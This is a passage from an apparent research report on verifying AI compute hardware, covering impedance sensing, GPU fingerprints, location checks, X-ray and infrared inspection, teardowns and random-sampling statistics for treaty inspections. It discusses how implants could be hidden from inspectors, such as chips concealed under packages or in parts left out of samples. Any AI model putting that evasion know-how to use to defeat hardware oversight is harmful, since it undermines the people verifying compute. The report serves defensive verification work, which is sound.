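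The method can also detect changes elsewhere in the same package. Recent AI accelerators often combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer. In *ChipletQuake* (2025), Tajik's group put sensors in one chiplet of a large FPGA and tried to detect changes in its neighbours. They loaded different circuits into an adjacent chiplet, changed which connections across the interposer were active, repeated the test with a more distant chiplet, and looked for tiny hardware Trojans. They detected the Trojans and the changes to the interposer. But they made these changes by reconfiguring the FPGA, which is easier to repeat than physical tampering and may not disturb the power network in the same way.

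All these comparisons need a measurement from a clean unit. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) tests whether a simulation based on the board's design files could replace that measurement. The researchers designed their own board, compared its measured impedance with the simulated curve, and examined the effect of adding or removing capacitors. The simulation worked only if they knew the approximate parasitic impedance of the components, the small unwanted resistance and inductance that every real part has. With those values, a verifier could check a board without first finding a unit that everyone accepts as clean, which would help if the factory were under suspicion.

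### Drift, and the step up to an AI server

These studies give better evidence that a change is visible than of how often an inspector would catch it. *ImpedanceVerif*, for example, reports a statistical distance between measurements of altered and unaltered hardware. A verifier would also need to know what share of altered boards the method detects at a tolerable rate of false alarms, measured across many boards of the same model. The published results do not include this detection rate for servers.

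Ageing makes false alarms more likely. Worn silicon has a different impedance from new silicon, which could help a buyer identify recycled chips sold as new, so the work on counterfeit chips measured new and artificially aged microcontrollers from two product families. The same difference could make an honest owner's three-year-old server look altered. *NonSense* (2026) tests related sensors built into FPGAs to detect tampering. The researchers aged one chip quickly by heating it to 85 °C and raising its core voltage by 20 percent. The sensor readings drifted most at the beginning, so a threshold set on a brand-new chip would soon be wrong. This suggests that a verifier should run a server for a while before recording its electrical baseline, even though there would be no baseline to check against during that time.

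Temperature is harder to correct for because it does not affect every sensor in the same way. In *NonSense*, some sensing circuits became faster as the chip warmed up, depending on their location. A GPU's temperature changes a lot between idling and full load, so a verifier would have to compare readings taken under the same conditions.

None of these experiments used a complete AI server. Tajik's group worked with FPGA boards, microcontrollers and a board of its own design, while *PDNPulse* (2022), from another group, tested seven commercial circuit boards. Tampering would be harder to detect in an AI server because so many components share its power network. If 1,000 nominally equal capacitors were connected in parallel and each typically differed from its nominal value by 10 percent, their total would vary by about 0.3 percent between clean boards, while one extra capacitor would add only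 0.1 percent. Comparing the board with a reference unit would probably miss the extra capacitor, but comparing it with its own baseline record might reveal it if temperature and ageing had moved the reading by less than 0.1 percent. Real measurements could do better than this simple sum because they cover many frequencies and places, but they could also do worse against an implant that has its own battery and barely connects to the power wiring.

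For now, impedance measurement is a promising way to choose which trays to open. A trial on a few hundred server boards, half of them with realistic implants, would show whether it should be used more widely.

### Fingerprints of individual accelerators

If the prover may have extracted a GPU's key, the verifier needs another way to recognise the chip. A GPU, like a physically unclonable function, has small random variations that make some of its circuits slightly faster than others. Software can measure these differences without changing the hardware.

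Tee and Happel did this with 24 NVIDIA H200s rented from a cloud provider. Happel works for TamperSec, the enclosure company. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. A starting number, the seed, determines random delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. This prevents the prover from answering every challenge with one stored reply. Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each.

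For each GPU and seed, Tee and Happel treated eight runs as the registered record and used the other two to test recognition. They matched a single run to the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every GPU correctly. But the sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that perfect score extends down to 98.5 percent. At that rate, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500. Accuracy would probably fall as the number of similar chips grew, unless the verifier collected more runs.

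Tee and Happel's test picked the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, so it would also have produced a match for an unregistered chip. A verifier has the harder task of determining whether the chip in the rack is the registered one. That requires a limit on how much two fingerprints may differ, with the same trade-off between missed substitutes and false alarms as in photographs of a seal. Tee and Happel also did not test whether the fingerprints survive shipping, a power cycle, changes of temperature or years of use, and they have not shown that an adversary could not imitate a chip with a fast enough simulation.

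Registration appears to take little GPU time. To use a new seed every week for five years, with eight recorded runs per seed, the verifier would need each GPU for about 1 hour and 40 minutes before delivery.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, instead measure how long each processing unit takes to reach each region of memory. The map of these times for one RTX 5090 hardly changed during six hours at full load. It was easy to distinguish from the map of an RTX PRO 6000, a different product, but the test did not include two GPUs of the same model. The maps are more convincing as a way to check the GPU model. On an H200, the 132 processing units split into two equal groups with different access times, while an older V100 showed no such split. A tenant could use this difference to discover that a provider had substituted an older type of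 GPU, even if its label or software identified it as the newer one.

These fingerprints identify only the silicon, so they are mainly useful for detecting substitution, including the replacement of a real server with a dummy. Alpay and Alpay do not try to prove that the firmware is intact, and an implant on the board might not affect a race between circuits inside the GPU.

### Location checks

A fingerprint or key can also help a verifier locate a GPU. A distant computer sends a challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel through optical fibre at speed *v*, about two-thirds of the speed of light, the GPU can be no farther away than ½*vt*. Alpay and Alpay used this method with 169 measuring points to place a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre where its provider said it was. A slow fingerprint weakens the limit. If a prover could make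 Tee and Happel's 2.9-second program run 1 percent faster, it would save 29 milliseconds and could move the GPU up to 2,900 kilometres farther away without the reply arriving late.

To curb smuggling, a US House committee approved a bill in March 2026 that would require location checks for advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites IEEE Spectrum. NVIDIA has since told specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, which lets NVIDIA verify the identity and location of their GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will also inspect equipment in person after delivery to confirm that it is still at an authorised site. A location check cannot show whether anyone has altered the server, because a GPU with an implant beside it can reply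 just as quickly as a clean one.

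## What can inspectors find by opening, X-raying or dismantling a server?

An implant that only reads signals on a wire can evade every electronic check, but inspectors can look for the implant itself because it takes up space and usually needs a connection to the board. The least invasive methods can leave the server running, while the most thorough ones destroy it.

| Method | What it can find | What it usually misses | Can the server return to service? |
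|---|---|---|---|
| External look and measurement | Damaged seals, wrong labels, leaking radio signals | Anything inside the case that stays quiet | Yes, often without stopping |
| Opening the case | Undeclared drives, extra boards, loose wires, antennas | Implants under chips, or disguised as ordinary parts | Yes, after some downtime and resealing |
| Comparing photographs of the boards | Added, missing or replaced parts on the surface | Anything below the surface | Yes, after some downtime and resealing |
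| X-rays and computed tomography | Hidden wires, inner board layers, the size and position of chips | The circuits on a chip | Usually, if the dose is low enough for the memory |
| Infrared imaging through the back of a chip | Substituted chips, large blocks of extra circuitry | Single logic gates, and any chip in a plastic package | Yes, if the cooling goes back on properly |
| Laboratory teardown | Features a few nanometres across | Parts the laboratory has no time to examine | No |

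### Outside and inside the case

An external inspection shows little about a server's interior, but inspectors can use it to test the equipment around the server. In the MIRI post, Cankaya proposes metal enclosures around groups of racks to block hidden radio signals. An inspector could put a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much of the signal leaks out. Cankaya thinks inspectors could check most of a data centre externally.

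Opening a server temporarily takes it out of use, but it exposes ordinary hardware the owner did not declare, such as an extra hard drive. An ultrasonic transmitter that sends data through the air would also be hard to hide, according to Cankaya, because it needs contact with the air and has no legitimate purpose in an AI server. The inspector should also remove the cooling plates, since they cover the accelerators and part of the surrounding board.

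An implant that looks like an ordinary component is much harder to recognise, and the markings on a part are poor evidence of what is inside it. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang recalls examining memory cards after a batch of products failed. The cards were all labelled with the same brand and capacity, but when he dissolved their plastic in acid, he found very different chips inside.

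### Comparing a board with a reference unit

A server board holds so many small parts that a person searching it by eye will get tired and miss things. Software can show the inspector where to look by comparing a photograph of the board with one of a reference unit. *ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) describes a program designed to find factory defects this way, such as missing or misaligned parts. The same steps would also reveal many kinds of tampering.

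The program first aligns the two images, much as software does with photographs of a seal. It pairs distinctive points that look alike and keeps a pair only if it is clearly a better match than the next candidate. It then adjusts the images to the same brightness, so that a dimmer lamp does not look like a change to the board.

Next, the program subtracts one image from the other. Single pixels contain a lot of random noise, so it considers the differences in a window of 5 by 5 pixels around each one. It then sorts all the pixels into 16 groups with similar differences and calculates a score for each group:

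MSE = (1 / 3N) × Σ (R − T)²

N is the number of pixels in the group. R and T are a pixel's brightness in the reference and test images, and the sum covers red, green and blue at every pixel. The program discards the groups with the lowest scores, because their pixels barely changed, and highlights the others on a picture of the board. A person then examines each highlighted spot to decide what it is.

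Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren tested the program on 18 pairs of photographs and two pairs of X-rays. It highlighted 87 percent of the pixels that had changed, and 80 percent of the pixels it highlighted were real changes. It marked at least part of every change, which is enough if a person will then examine the spot. But with only 20 pairs, the true miss rate could be as high as about one board in seven. The test also did not include an opponent trying to disguise an implant.

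Piliposyan (2023), in *Investigation into Detection of Hardware Trojans on Printed Circuit Boards*, trained a neural network to find added components in photographs from an ordinary digital camera. Its accuracy was 95.1 percent for parts as small as 4 square millimetres and 96.1 percent for parts larger than 280 square millimetres, with an average of 95.6 percent. Accuracy varied little with size, but many ordinary capacitors are much smaller than 4 square millimetres. The accuracy figures also count missed implants and false alarms together. If the program wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of clean trays, a site with 25,000 trays would have 1,100 to re-examine.

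*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* reports better results, with anomalies detected at over 99 percent accuracy. The system's training images came from clean production boards and degraded scrap boards. Scrap boards probably differ from clean ones more obviously than a carefully altered board would, so that accuracy may not hold against a skilled attacker.

Laboratories could compare such methods more fairly by testing them on the same altered boards. A NIST report, *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022), recommends making standard test articles for this purpose. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, finds that papers proposing new inspection methods often cite Bloomberg's Supermicro story as motivation but rarely discuss implementation errors or the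 overall security design. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), for example, centers its case for automated visual inspection on that unproven story.

### Differences with an innocent explanation

Many of the highlighted spots will be unrelated to tampering. Manufacturers often approve several suppliers for the same part and use whichever has stock. They also revise a board during production to correct a fault or replace a component that is no longer available. Solder joints vary slightly, and a technician may have changed a connector. In one of the 20 image pairs, Fridman and colleagues' program highlighted differences that human experts considered harmless.

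Suppose the software highlights a grey inductor where the reference unit has a black one. The inspector can look up the grey part in the bill of materials, which lists every part on the board and should include approved substitutes. If the difference is still unexplained, the revision history may show that boards with later serial numbers use the grey part, or the repair log may show that somebody replaced the original. *Framework for Automatic PCB Marking Detection and Recognition for Hardware Assurance* (2023) proposes software that could speed up this work by reading the markings on a board and checking them against manufacturers' logos, standard resistor values and a library of known malicious designs.

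Before announcing which trays it will open, the verifier should get these records from the maker, not the prover. Otherwise, a cheating prover could wait to see what the inspectors found and then produce a matching change notice. Even a genuine record shows only that the maker approved a grey inductor in that position, and an attacker who has read it can make an implant look like one. If the substitute is in a sensitive position, such as beside the management controller, the inspector should also X-ray it and compare it with the same part bought directly from the supplier.

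A baseline record avoids much of this work because a board keeps the same revision and parts unless somebody repairs it. Apple can compare its AI servers with such a record because it photographs their components at the factory. A verifier that arrives after the servers are in use has no such photographs and must depend on the maker's records, which the maker may be reluctant to share. Booth and colleagues found through a workshop and industry interviews that companies need a way to exchange measurements and product histories confidentially.

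### X-rays and tomography

A photograph cannot show the inside of a circuit board, which Piliposyan notes may have up to 30 layers with components embedded between them. X-rays pass through plastic and fibreglass more easily than through metal, so they reveal solder, copper tracks and the fine wires inside chip packages. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) lists things an inspector can find, including missing or misaligned components, joined or broken tracks, and tracks of uneven thickness.

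A single X-ray image shows all the layers of a circuit board on top of one another. Computed tomography (CT) combines many images from different angles into a three-dimensional model, which the inspector can examine layer by layer. But a scan of a larger area shows less detail. With a detector 2,000 pixels wide, the best possible resolution is about 0.2 millimetres for a region 400 millimetres across and about 0.01 millimetres for a region 20 millimetres across. A sensible inspector would X-ray the whole board first, then use CT on the places that look odd or matter most.

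X-rays reveal much less about the chips themselves. Silicon is nearly transparent to the kind of X-rays used at airports, so an image can show a chip's size and the position of its wires but little of its circuitry, according to Huang. A substitute chip with the right dimensions and wiring could therefore look genuine.

People who have worked with X-rays disagree about how much an attacker could still hide. In slides for a talk on reverse engineering circuit boards, Tarnovsky (2017) claims that "practically nothing can be hidden" from X-rays. Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, tried hiding bare chips inside a circuit board and under another chip's package. After photographing and X-raying the results, they concluded that such changes are "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". Their experiment is the better guide to what a skilled attacker could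 hide, because they concealed the chips deliberately, while Tarnovsky was mainly showing how to trace a board's design. But they used non-functional devices, and a working implant also needs power and a way to reach the signals, which gives an inspector more to look for.

X-rays can also harm memory chips, which store data as tiny electric charges. SMT007 Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which engineers X-rayed processors with built-in memory, varying the X-ray settings and the thickness of the board, and then ran a standard memory test. The circuit board absorbs some of the radiation, so the dose the chips receive depends on the direction of the beam. Before a server returns to service, the inspector should know the total dose it received and test its memory.

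Few organisations could X-ray every server they own, because the work requires special facilities, expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time for each device (*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, 2026).

### Seeing through the back of a chip

Infrared light can show some of the circuitry that X-rays miss. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor can still detect light in that range. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and shone light of 1,070 nanometres through the back of chips already mounted on circuit boards. The light reflected off the lowest layer of metal and formed an image of the layout. He calls the method IRIS, short for Infra-Red, In-Situ. It does not damage the chip, and its equipment is much cheaper than the roughly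 million-dollar laser instrument used in an earlier method.

The images cannot resolve anything much smaller than a micrometre. On a chip made with a 28-nanometre process, a typical logic gate is about 0.8 micrometres tall, and gates on a current accelerator are much smaller. An inspector can still see larger blocks, such as memory arrays and the circuits that connect the chip to the board. Even on chips from processes below 10 nanometres, Huang expects to be able to measure a memory array to within a few rows or columns.

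Infrared imaging with IRIS could work well against an attacker who replaces a whole chip after the server leaves the factory, because a different chip would almost certainly have a different layout. It is much weaker against a small change to the circuit, so Huang suggests combining it with a self-test built into the chip. The test would have to be complicated enough that any circuit able to fake the right answers would be large enough to see in infrared. The test has to be part of the chip's original design, so an inspector could not add it to servers already in use.

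IRIS works only if the back of the silicon is exposed. On large accelerators, removing the cooling plate and any metal lid often exposes it. But accelerator chips are far larger than those in Huang's paper, which were 3.9 and 8 millimetres wide. His later, automated machine photographs a chip in patches 0.8 millimetres wide, which software then joins, according to bunnie studios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024). If each patch were square, an accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres would need at least 1,250 of them. At three seconds each, that would take about an hour, plus the time to remove and refit the cooling.

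An accelerator package also contains stacks of memory chips, and infrared would probably show only the top chip in each stack because that chip's metal blocks the view of those below. Accelerator makers do not publish their chip layouts, so an inspector could compare several units of the same model but would not know what most of the blocks were for. For now, IRIS looks more useful for the small security and management chips in a server, if their packaging is suitable.

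### Does a full teardown favour the inspector?

In a laboratory teardown, which leaves the server unusable, technicians can remove every part from the board, cut through the board, dissolve the chip packages and examine the silicon with an electron microscope. The microscope can show individual transistors, but it images only the surface, so technicians must first etch or polish away the layers above them.

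Cankaya expects teardowns to deter cheating, but he says he is not sure whether they ultimately favour the inspector or the hider. He offers only his intuition that a capable agency would greatly increase the risk for a cheater.

The inspector's strongest advantages are time and secrecy. An agency that takes a tray away can study it for months with any instrument it owns. The prover has to hide the implant before knowing which instruments the agency will use, and cannot test whether they would miss it. In the early 1980s, as Booth and colleagues recount, the Soviet Union intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered them to record and transmit keystrokes. In 1984 the NSA shipped the embassy's equipment back to the United States, where technicians using X-rays found the implants inside a metal bar in the typewriters. Some of the typewriters had been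 in use in Moscow for years without anyone there finding the implants.

The strongest argument that a hider could succeed is the size of the search. A rack contains thousands of packaged chips, and the most detailed methods are extremely slow. FICS Research (2021), a hardware security group at the University of Florida, lists milling rates of 20 to 2,000 cubic micrometres per second for its ion-beam instruments. Even at the fastest rate, removing one cubic millimetre would take almost six days. The laboratory therefore has to choose a few places to examine closely, and a prover with identical servers can practise on them to learn what an inspection of the obvious places would find. A state could also make a chip that does both the original part's job and a secret one, in a package that looks the same under X-ray.

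The inspector probably has the advantage in finding an added part, because X-rays and a good reference unit can narrow the search before slower instruments are needed. The hider has the advantage with a custom-made replacement for a genuine chip, unless the laboratory happens to examine that chip's silicon. Cankaya suggests concentrating on components that are both cheap to replace and good hiding places. The verifier could then take apart many copies of the same part and would depend less on a lucky choice.

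### Existing rules for inspecting parts

SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (2022) is an electronics industry standard for comparing X-ray images, covering film, digital and CT methods. The inspector checks that a part's internal construction matches that of an exemplar, or reference unit. Without one, the inspector compares parts from a uniform batch with one another, using the available technical data. The method can also reveal damage from heat or rough handling that occurred when a part was removed from an earlier board. Such damage could be a clue in a server too, since an attacker may have to remove a chip to hide something beneath it. But the standard is for individual suspect parts and does not explain how to search a complete server.

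*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI companies. The draft adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls to describe protection against the most capable states, including operations with budgets of up to a billion dollars. Under control SR-10, it recommends physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques "such as radiographic examination, material analysis, and electrical testing". Under SR-5(2), it recommends testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they isolate their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.

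Cankaya overstates the SL5 Standard in writing that it mandates comparing components with a known-good reference, citing controls SR-10 and SR-5(2). SR-10 lists radiography as an example but does not mention a reference unit. The guidance for SR-5(2) concerns only how the accelerators behave, and X-rays appear under that control only in NIST's general list of possible assessments. The document is a preliminary version of a voluntary standard from a non-profit group, and its guidance on these controls sets no image resolution, sample size or limit on false alarms.

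### What the owner risks

A company that follows the SL5 draft can inspect its own servers or hire somebody it trusts to do it. Under a treaty, the owner has to consider what an inspector from a hostile state might learn or leave behind.

The hardware can be as sensitive as the data on its drives. Detailed images of a custom accelerator could help a rival copy it, or help an intelligence service plan an implant for the next shipment. A standard NVIDIA tray is less sensitive because the inspector's government may be able to examine one elsewhere. The owner could keep the drives to protect its data, but they would then be an obvious place to hide something. A better option would be for both sides to watch a technician erase, X-ray, dismantle and then destroy the drives.

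A machine could instead compare the images internally and show the inspector only whether they match. Arms-control researchers have developed similar devices, called information barriers, to check nuclear warheads without revealing their design. This is harder for servers because the images can also differ for innocent reasons, so someone has to look at each difference to judge it. The machine could show only a small area around each difference, but if many were unexplained, the owner would still have to reveal much of the board.

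An inspector could also install an implant. Huang warns of an "evil courier" who tampers with a chip while it travels to or from a distant laboratory. To guard against tampering during an inspection at the data centre, the owner's technicians can handle the server while the inspector directs them and watches. After an off-site inspection, the owner would have to search the returned tray as carefully as the verifier had. The simplest protection is never to put that tray back into service, though somebody then has to pay for a new one. A destructive teardown rules out reuse, so in this respect it is safer for the owner than an X-ray at a foreign laboratory.

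## How many servers must be inspected?

A verifier cannot take apart every server in a data centre, and X-raying them all would be slow, so it has to examine a sample and judge the rest from the result. If it chooses the sample at random, the prover cannot know in advance which servers will escape inspection.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a prover has altered a share p of its servers, and an inspector picks one at random. The chance that it is clean is 1 − p. If the inspector picks n servers, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore:

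P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya gives this formula in the MIRI post. It assumes that an inspection always exposes an altered server. If p is 1 percent, 300 inspections have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered server, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If p is 0.1 percent, the same chance requires 3,000 inspections. In general, the required sample is about 2.3/p for a 90 percent chance, 3/p for 95 percent, and 4.6/p for 99 percent.

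After 300 clean inspections, a verifier can be fairly confident that the prover has altered less than 1 percent of the servers. But at a site with 25,000 compute trays, the prover could still have altered almost 250 of them.

### Why the size of the fleet hardly matters

The formula has no term for the total number of servers. If 1 percent of them are altered, a random sample of 300 will contain three altered ones on average, whether the fleet has 10,000 servers or 10 million.

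This is slightly inaccurate for small fleets because an inspector doesn't check the same server twice. Each clean server that leaves the pool makes the next draw a little more likely to hit an altered one. For a fleet of N servers, k of them altered, the exact formula is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n servers from N, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only clean servers. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies this formula to audits of confidential data. If 5 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are checked, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is 41 percent. The simpler formula gives 39 percent.

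The next table shows the exact result of 300 inspections when 1 percent of the fleet is altered.

| Servers in the fleet | Altered servers | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 95.1% |

A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests extensive tests on a small random sample of newly made devices, for example one in 1,000. If 1 percent of devices were altered, testing 1,000 from a batch of a million would almost certainly find an altered one. In a batch of 10,000, the same rule would mean testing only ten, with about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

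### Inspections that miss things

An inspector may examine an altered server and notice nothing. If s is the chance of spotting the alteration, each inspection succeeds with probability ps, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 1 percent of servers have been tampered with (p) and an inspection detects tampering 50 percent of the time (s), 300 inspections have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one tampered server. The chance would be 95 percent if inspections never missed tampering. With s at 50 percent, inspectors would need about 600 inspections to reach 95 percent. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard for checking plant shipments, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), also accounts for missed detections, listing "efficacy of detection" as a separate parameter.

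The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting tampering. As with identical seals, this assumption fails if the prover has a technique that the inspectors can't detect at all. If there is a 50 percent chance that the prover has such a technique, 300 inspections will detect tampering only about 48 percent of the time, and no number of inspections can raise that above 50 percent.

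### When one altered server is enough

Random sampling works badly against very rare tampering. If one server in a fleet of 10,000 has been altered, inspecting 300 at random will miss it 97 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding it would require inspecting 9,500. Repeating the inspections helps if they do not damage the servers and the implant stays in place. Inspecting a new random sample of 300 every month gives a 31 percent chance of finding the altered server within a year and an 84 percent chance within five.

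A thief who wants model weights may need only one server. According to the MIRI post, the fast memory in a modern rack can hold more than two copies of even the largest models, so an implant in the right rack could steal a complete set of weights if it could send them out fast enough. Against this threat, the owner should use cheaper checks, such as seals and attestation, on every server and save closer inspection for the most likely targets, such as trays that have just come back from repair. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI companies allows inspections at random, at set intervals, or in response to signs of tampering, and a company could combine all three.

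Hidden training usually needs many chips, so random sampling is much more likely to catch it. Nuclear inspectors already plan this way and don't try to find every missing gram of material. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

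*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes a similar calculation for AI chips. In its plan, each chip records a hash of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. An inspector who examines a chip from a forbidden training run should find either an incriminating record or signs of tampering with the recording system. A chip has a 95 percent chance of making at least one record in 30 days, and this probability plays the same role as s.

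A training run of about 10^25 operations would occupy 314 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, the verifier has to inspect 771 a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. A run about 13 times larger would occupy about 4,000 chips, and the verifier would have to inspect only 60 a year. The owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the verifier has more opportunities to sample each one. The number of inspections required rises as chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, because the same training needs fewer chips.

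The prover may not have to alter every server used in a hidden run. Suppose the run uses 4,000 accelerators in a fleet of 25,000 trays, with four accelerators in each tray. If all 1,000 participating trays need an implant, inspecting about 75 trays gives a 95 percent chance of finding one. If one implant can serve a whole rack of 72 accelerators, the prover needs only 56 implants, and the verifier has to inspect about 1,300 trays for the same chance. The verifier therefore has to estimate the smallest number of alterations that would make cheating worthwhile.

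International inspectors have worked on a comparable scale. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a world with 2.5 billion AI chips in which a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories. But looking at a seal or weighing a container is much quicker than X-raying a compute tray, so comparing the number of items understates the work of inspecting chips.

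### What teardowns cost

Cankaya assumes a price of $4 million per rack. At that price, taking apart ten racks would destroy $40 million of hardware. If 1 percent of racks were altered, inspecting ten would give about a 10 percent chance of finding an altered one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would mean taking apart 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion.

The verifier can learn much more for the same money by drawing single trays from many racks than by inspecting whole racks. Trays from the same rack are likely to share the same history, so a second one adds little information. Ten racks contain 180 trays, and 180 trays drawn separately would cost no more. If the prover has put implants in every tray of 1 percent of the racks, the separately drawn trays have an 84 percent chance of including at least one altered tray. The verifier would still need a separate sample of the racks' switches and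 power equipment.

A verifier can afford much larger samples of cheaper parts. Cankaya notes that optical transceivers sell for hundreds of dollars each. At $500 each, a verifier could destroy 300 for $150,000 or 3,000 for $1.5 million. Inspecting 3,000 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered transceiver if 0.1 percent had been altered. But it would not detect implants in the network cards or the management controllers. A prover that knows which parts the verifier takes apart will hide its implants in the others, so every part that could plausibly hide an implant needs some chance of being selected.

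Time is also a constraint. Baker and colleagues worry that stripping and scanning a random sample of chips layer by layer could be too slow to detect tampering in time, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* reports that electronics laboratories usually apply their strongest tests only to small samples, high-risk batches, or devices that another test has flagged. A treaty verifier could similarly X-ray several hundred trays, then dismantle the suspicious ones, along with a few random trays that looked clean to check for tampering the X-rays missed.

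### A fair draw

These calculations fail if the prover can influence the selection or replace a server before the inspectors reach it. The simplest safeguard is to let the verifier choose. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed launchers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), the inspecting side could choose one missile and count its warheads. In a data centre, though, the prover might worry that a hostile verifier would choose the servers that reveal the most secrets.

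Using a public source of randomness to select the servers would prevent either side from choosing them. Karamuk and colleagues designed a method like this for data. The owner first commits to a complete list of items by registering their hashes with several independent computers. A few seconds later, a random number from a public beacon determines the sample. The beacon is a network that publishes a new number every three seconds, which no single member can control or predict. The owner can't know the number when it registers the list, and anyone can later repeat the calculation to check the selection.

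A cheater could register several versions of the list and reveal only the one with the most favorable sample. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are checked, the cheater escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one draw and 88 percent of the time with the best of five. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the parties agree on a name for each audit beforehand, and each registration computer accepts only one list under that name. The audit fails if a draw is abandoned or the owner cannot produce a selected item. For servers, the rule about missing items would stop a dishonest owner from hiding an altered tray by claiming it was lost, but an honest owner would need to report broken and removed trays before the draw.

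A hash stops the prover from changing the list unnoticed, but it doesn't stop changes to the hardware. If the prover learns at noon which trays will be inspected, it could remove an implant by evening. The inspectors should therefore already be in the building when the beacon publishes its number, with the prover's technicians outside and cameras covering the aisles. They should then go straight to the selected trays and seal them. Baker suggests watching the exits during an inspection and requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't always claim to have just shipped the selected ones elsewhere.

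Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a cheaper way to catch smugglers. The US government would select random serial numbers, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. Replacements from a reserve stock would limit downtime. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time but leaves enough time to remove an implant, so the method is better for checking location than for detecting tampering.

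Inspectors also have to confirm that they have received the right unit. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the group staged thousands of replica servers, and that two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto replicas before a government inspection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of those men, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

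Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching on the selected chip and using attestation to confirm its identity, to rule out replicas. If the prover might have extracted the chip's key, the verifier should also compare the tray with its baseline record. Inspectors also need to count the machines in the building and search for undeclared ones, because a draw can select only servers on the list.

### False alarms

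Inspecting more servers makes a verifier more likely to find tampering, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If an inspection wrongly flags 1 percent of clean servers, 300 inspections of a fleet with no tampering produce three false alarms on average and have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. If the prover has altered 1 percent of the servers and inspectors detect half of the altered servers they examine, the average number of alarms, true and false, rises only to about 4.5.

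Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the prover is cheating on this scale. If it then learns that at least one server raised an alarm, it should increase its estimate only to about 10.4 percent, because an honest prover's fleet would probably have raised one too.

A second, more careful examination makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose a laboratory confirms every real implant but only one in 1,000 false alarms. The chance of a confirmed false alarm in the whole sample falls to 0.3 percent, and a confirmed finding should raise the verifier's estimate of the probability of tampering from 10 percent to about 97 percent. The first inspection can therefore be fairly sensitive, as long as the parties treat its alarms as a reason to look again and not as proof of a violation.

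### Who altered the server?

A confirmed implant shows that someone tampered with the server but not who did it. Baker thinks violations of chip accounts would be manageable to attribute because inspectors could tie them to a particular facility, its owner and its host state, and then investigate further. This reasoning works well when thousands of chips are missing but is less convincing for one implant, which a third country could have added during shipping. The prover might also accuse the verifier's inspectors of planting it.

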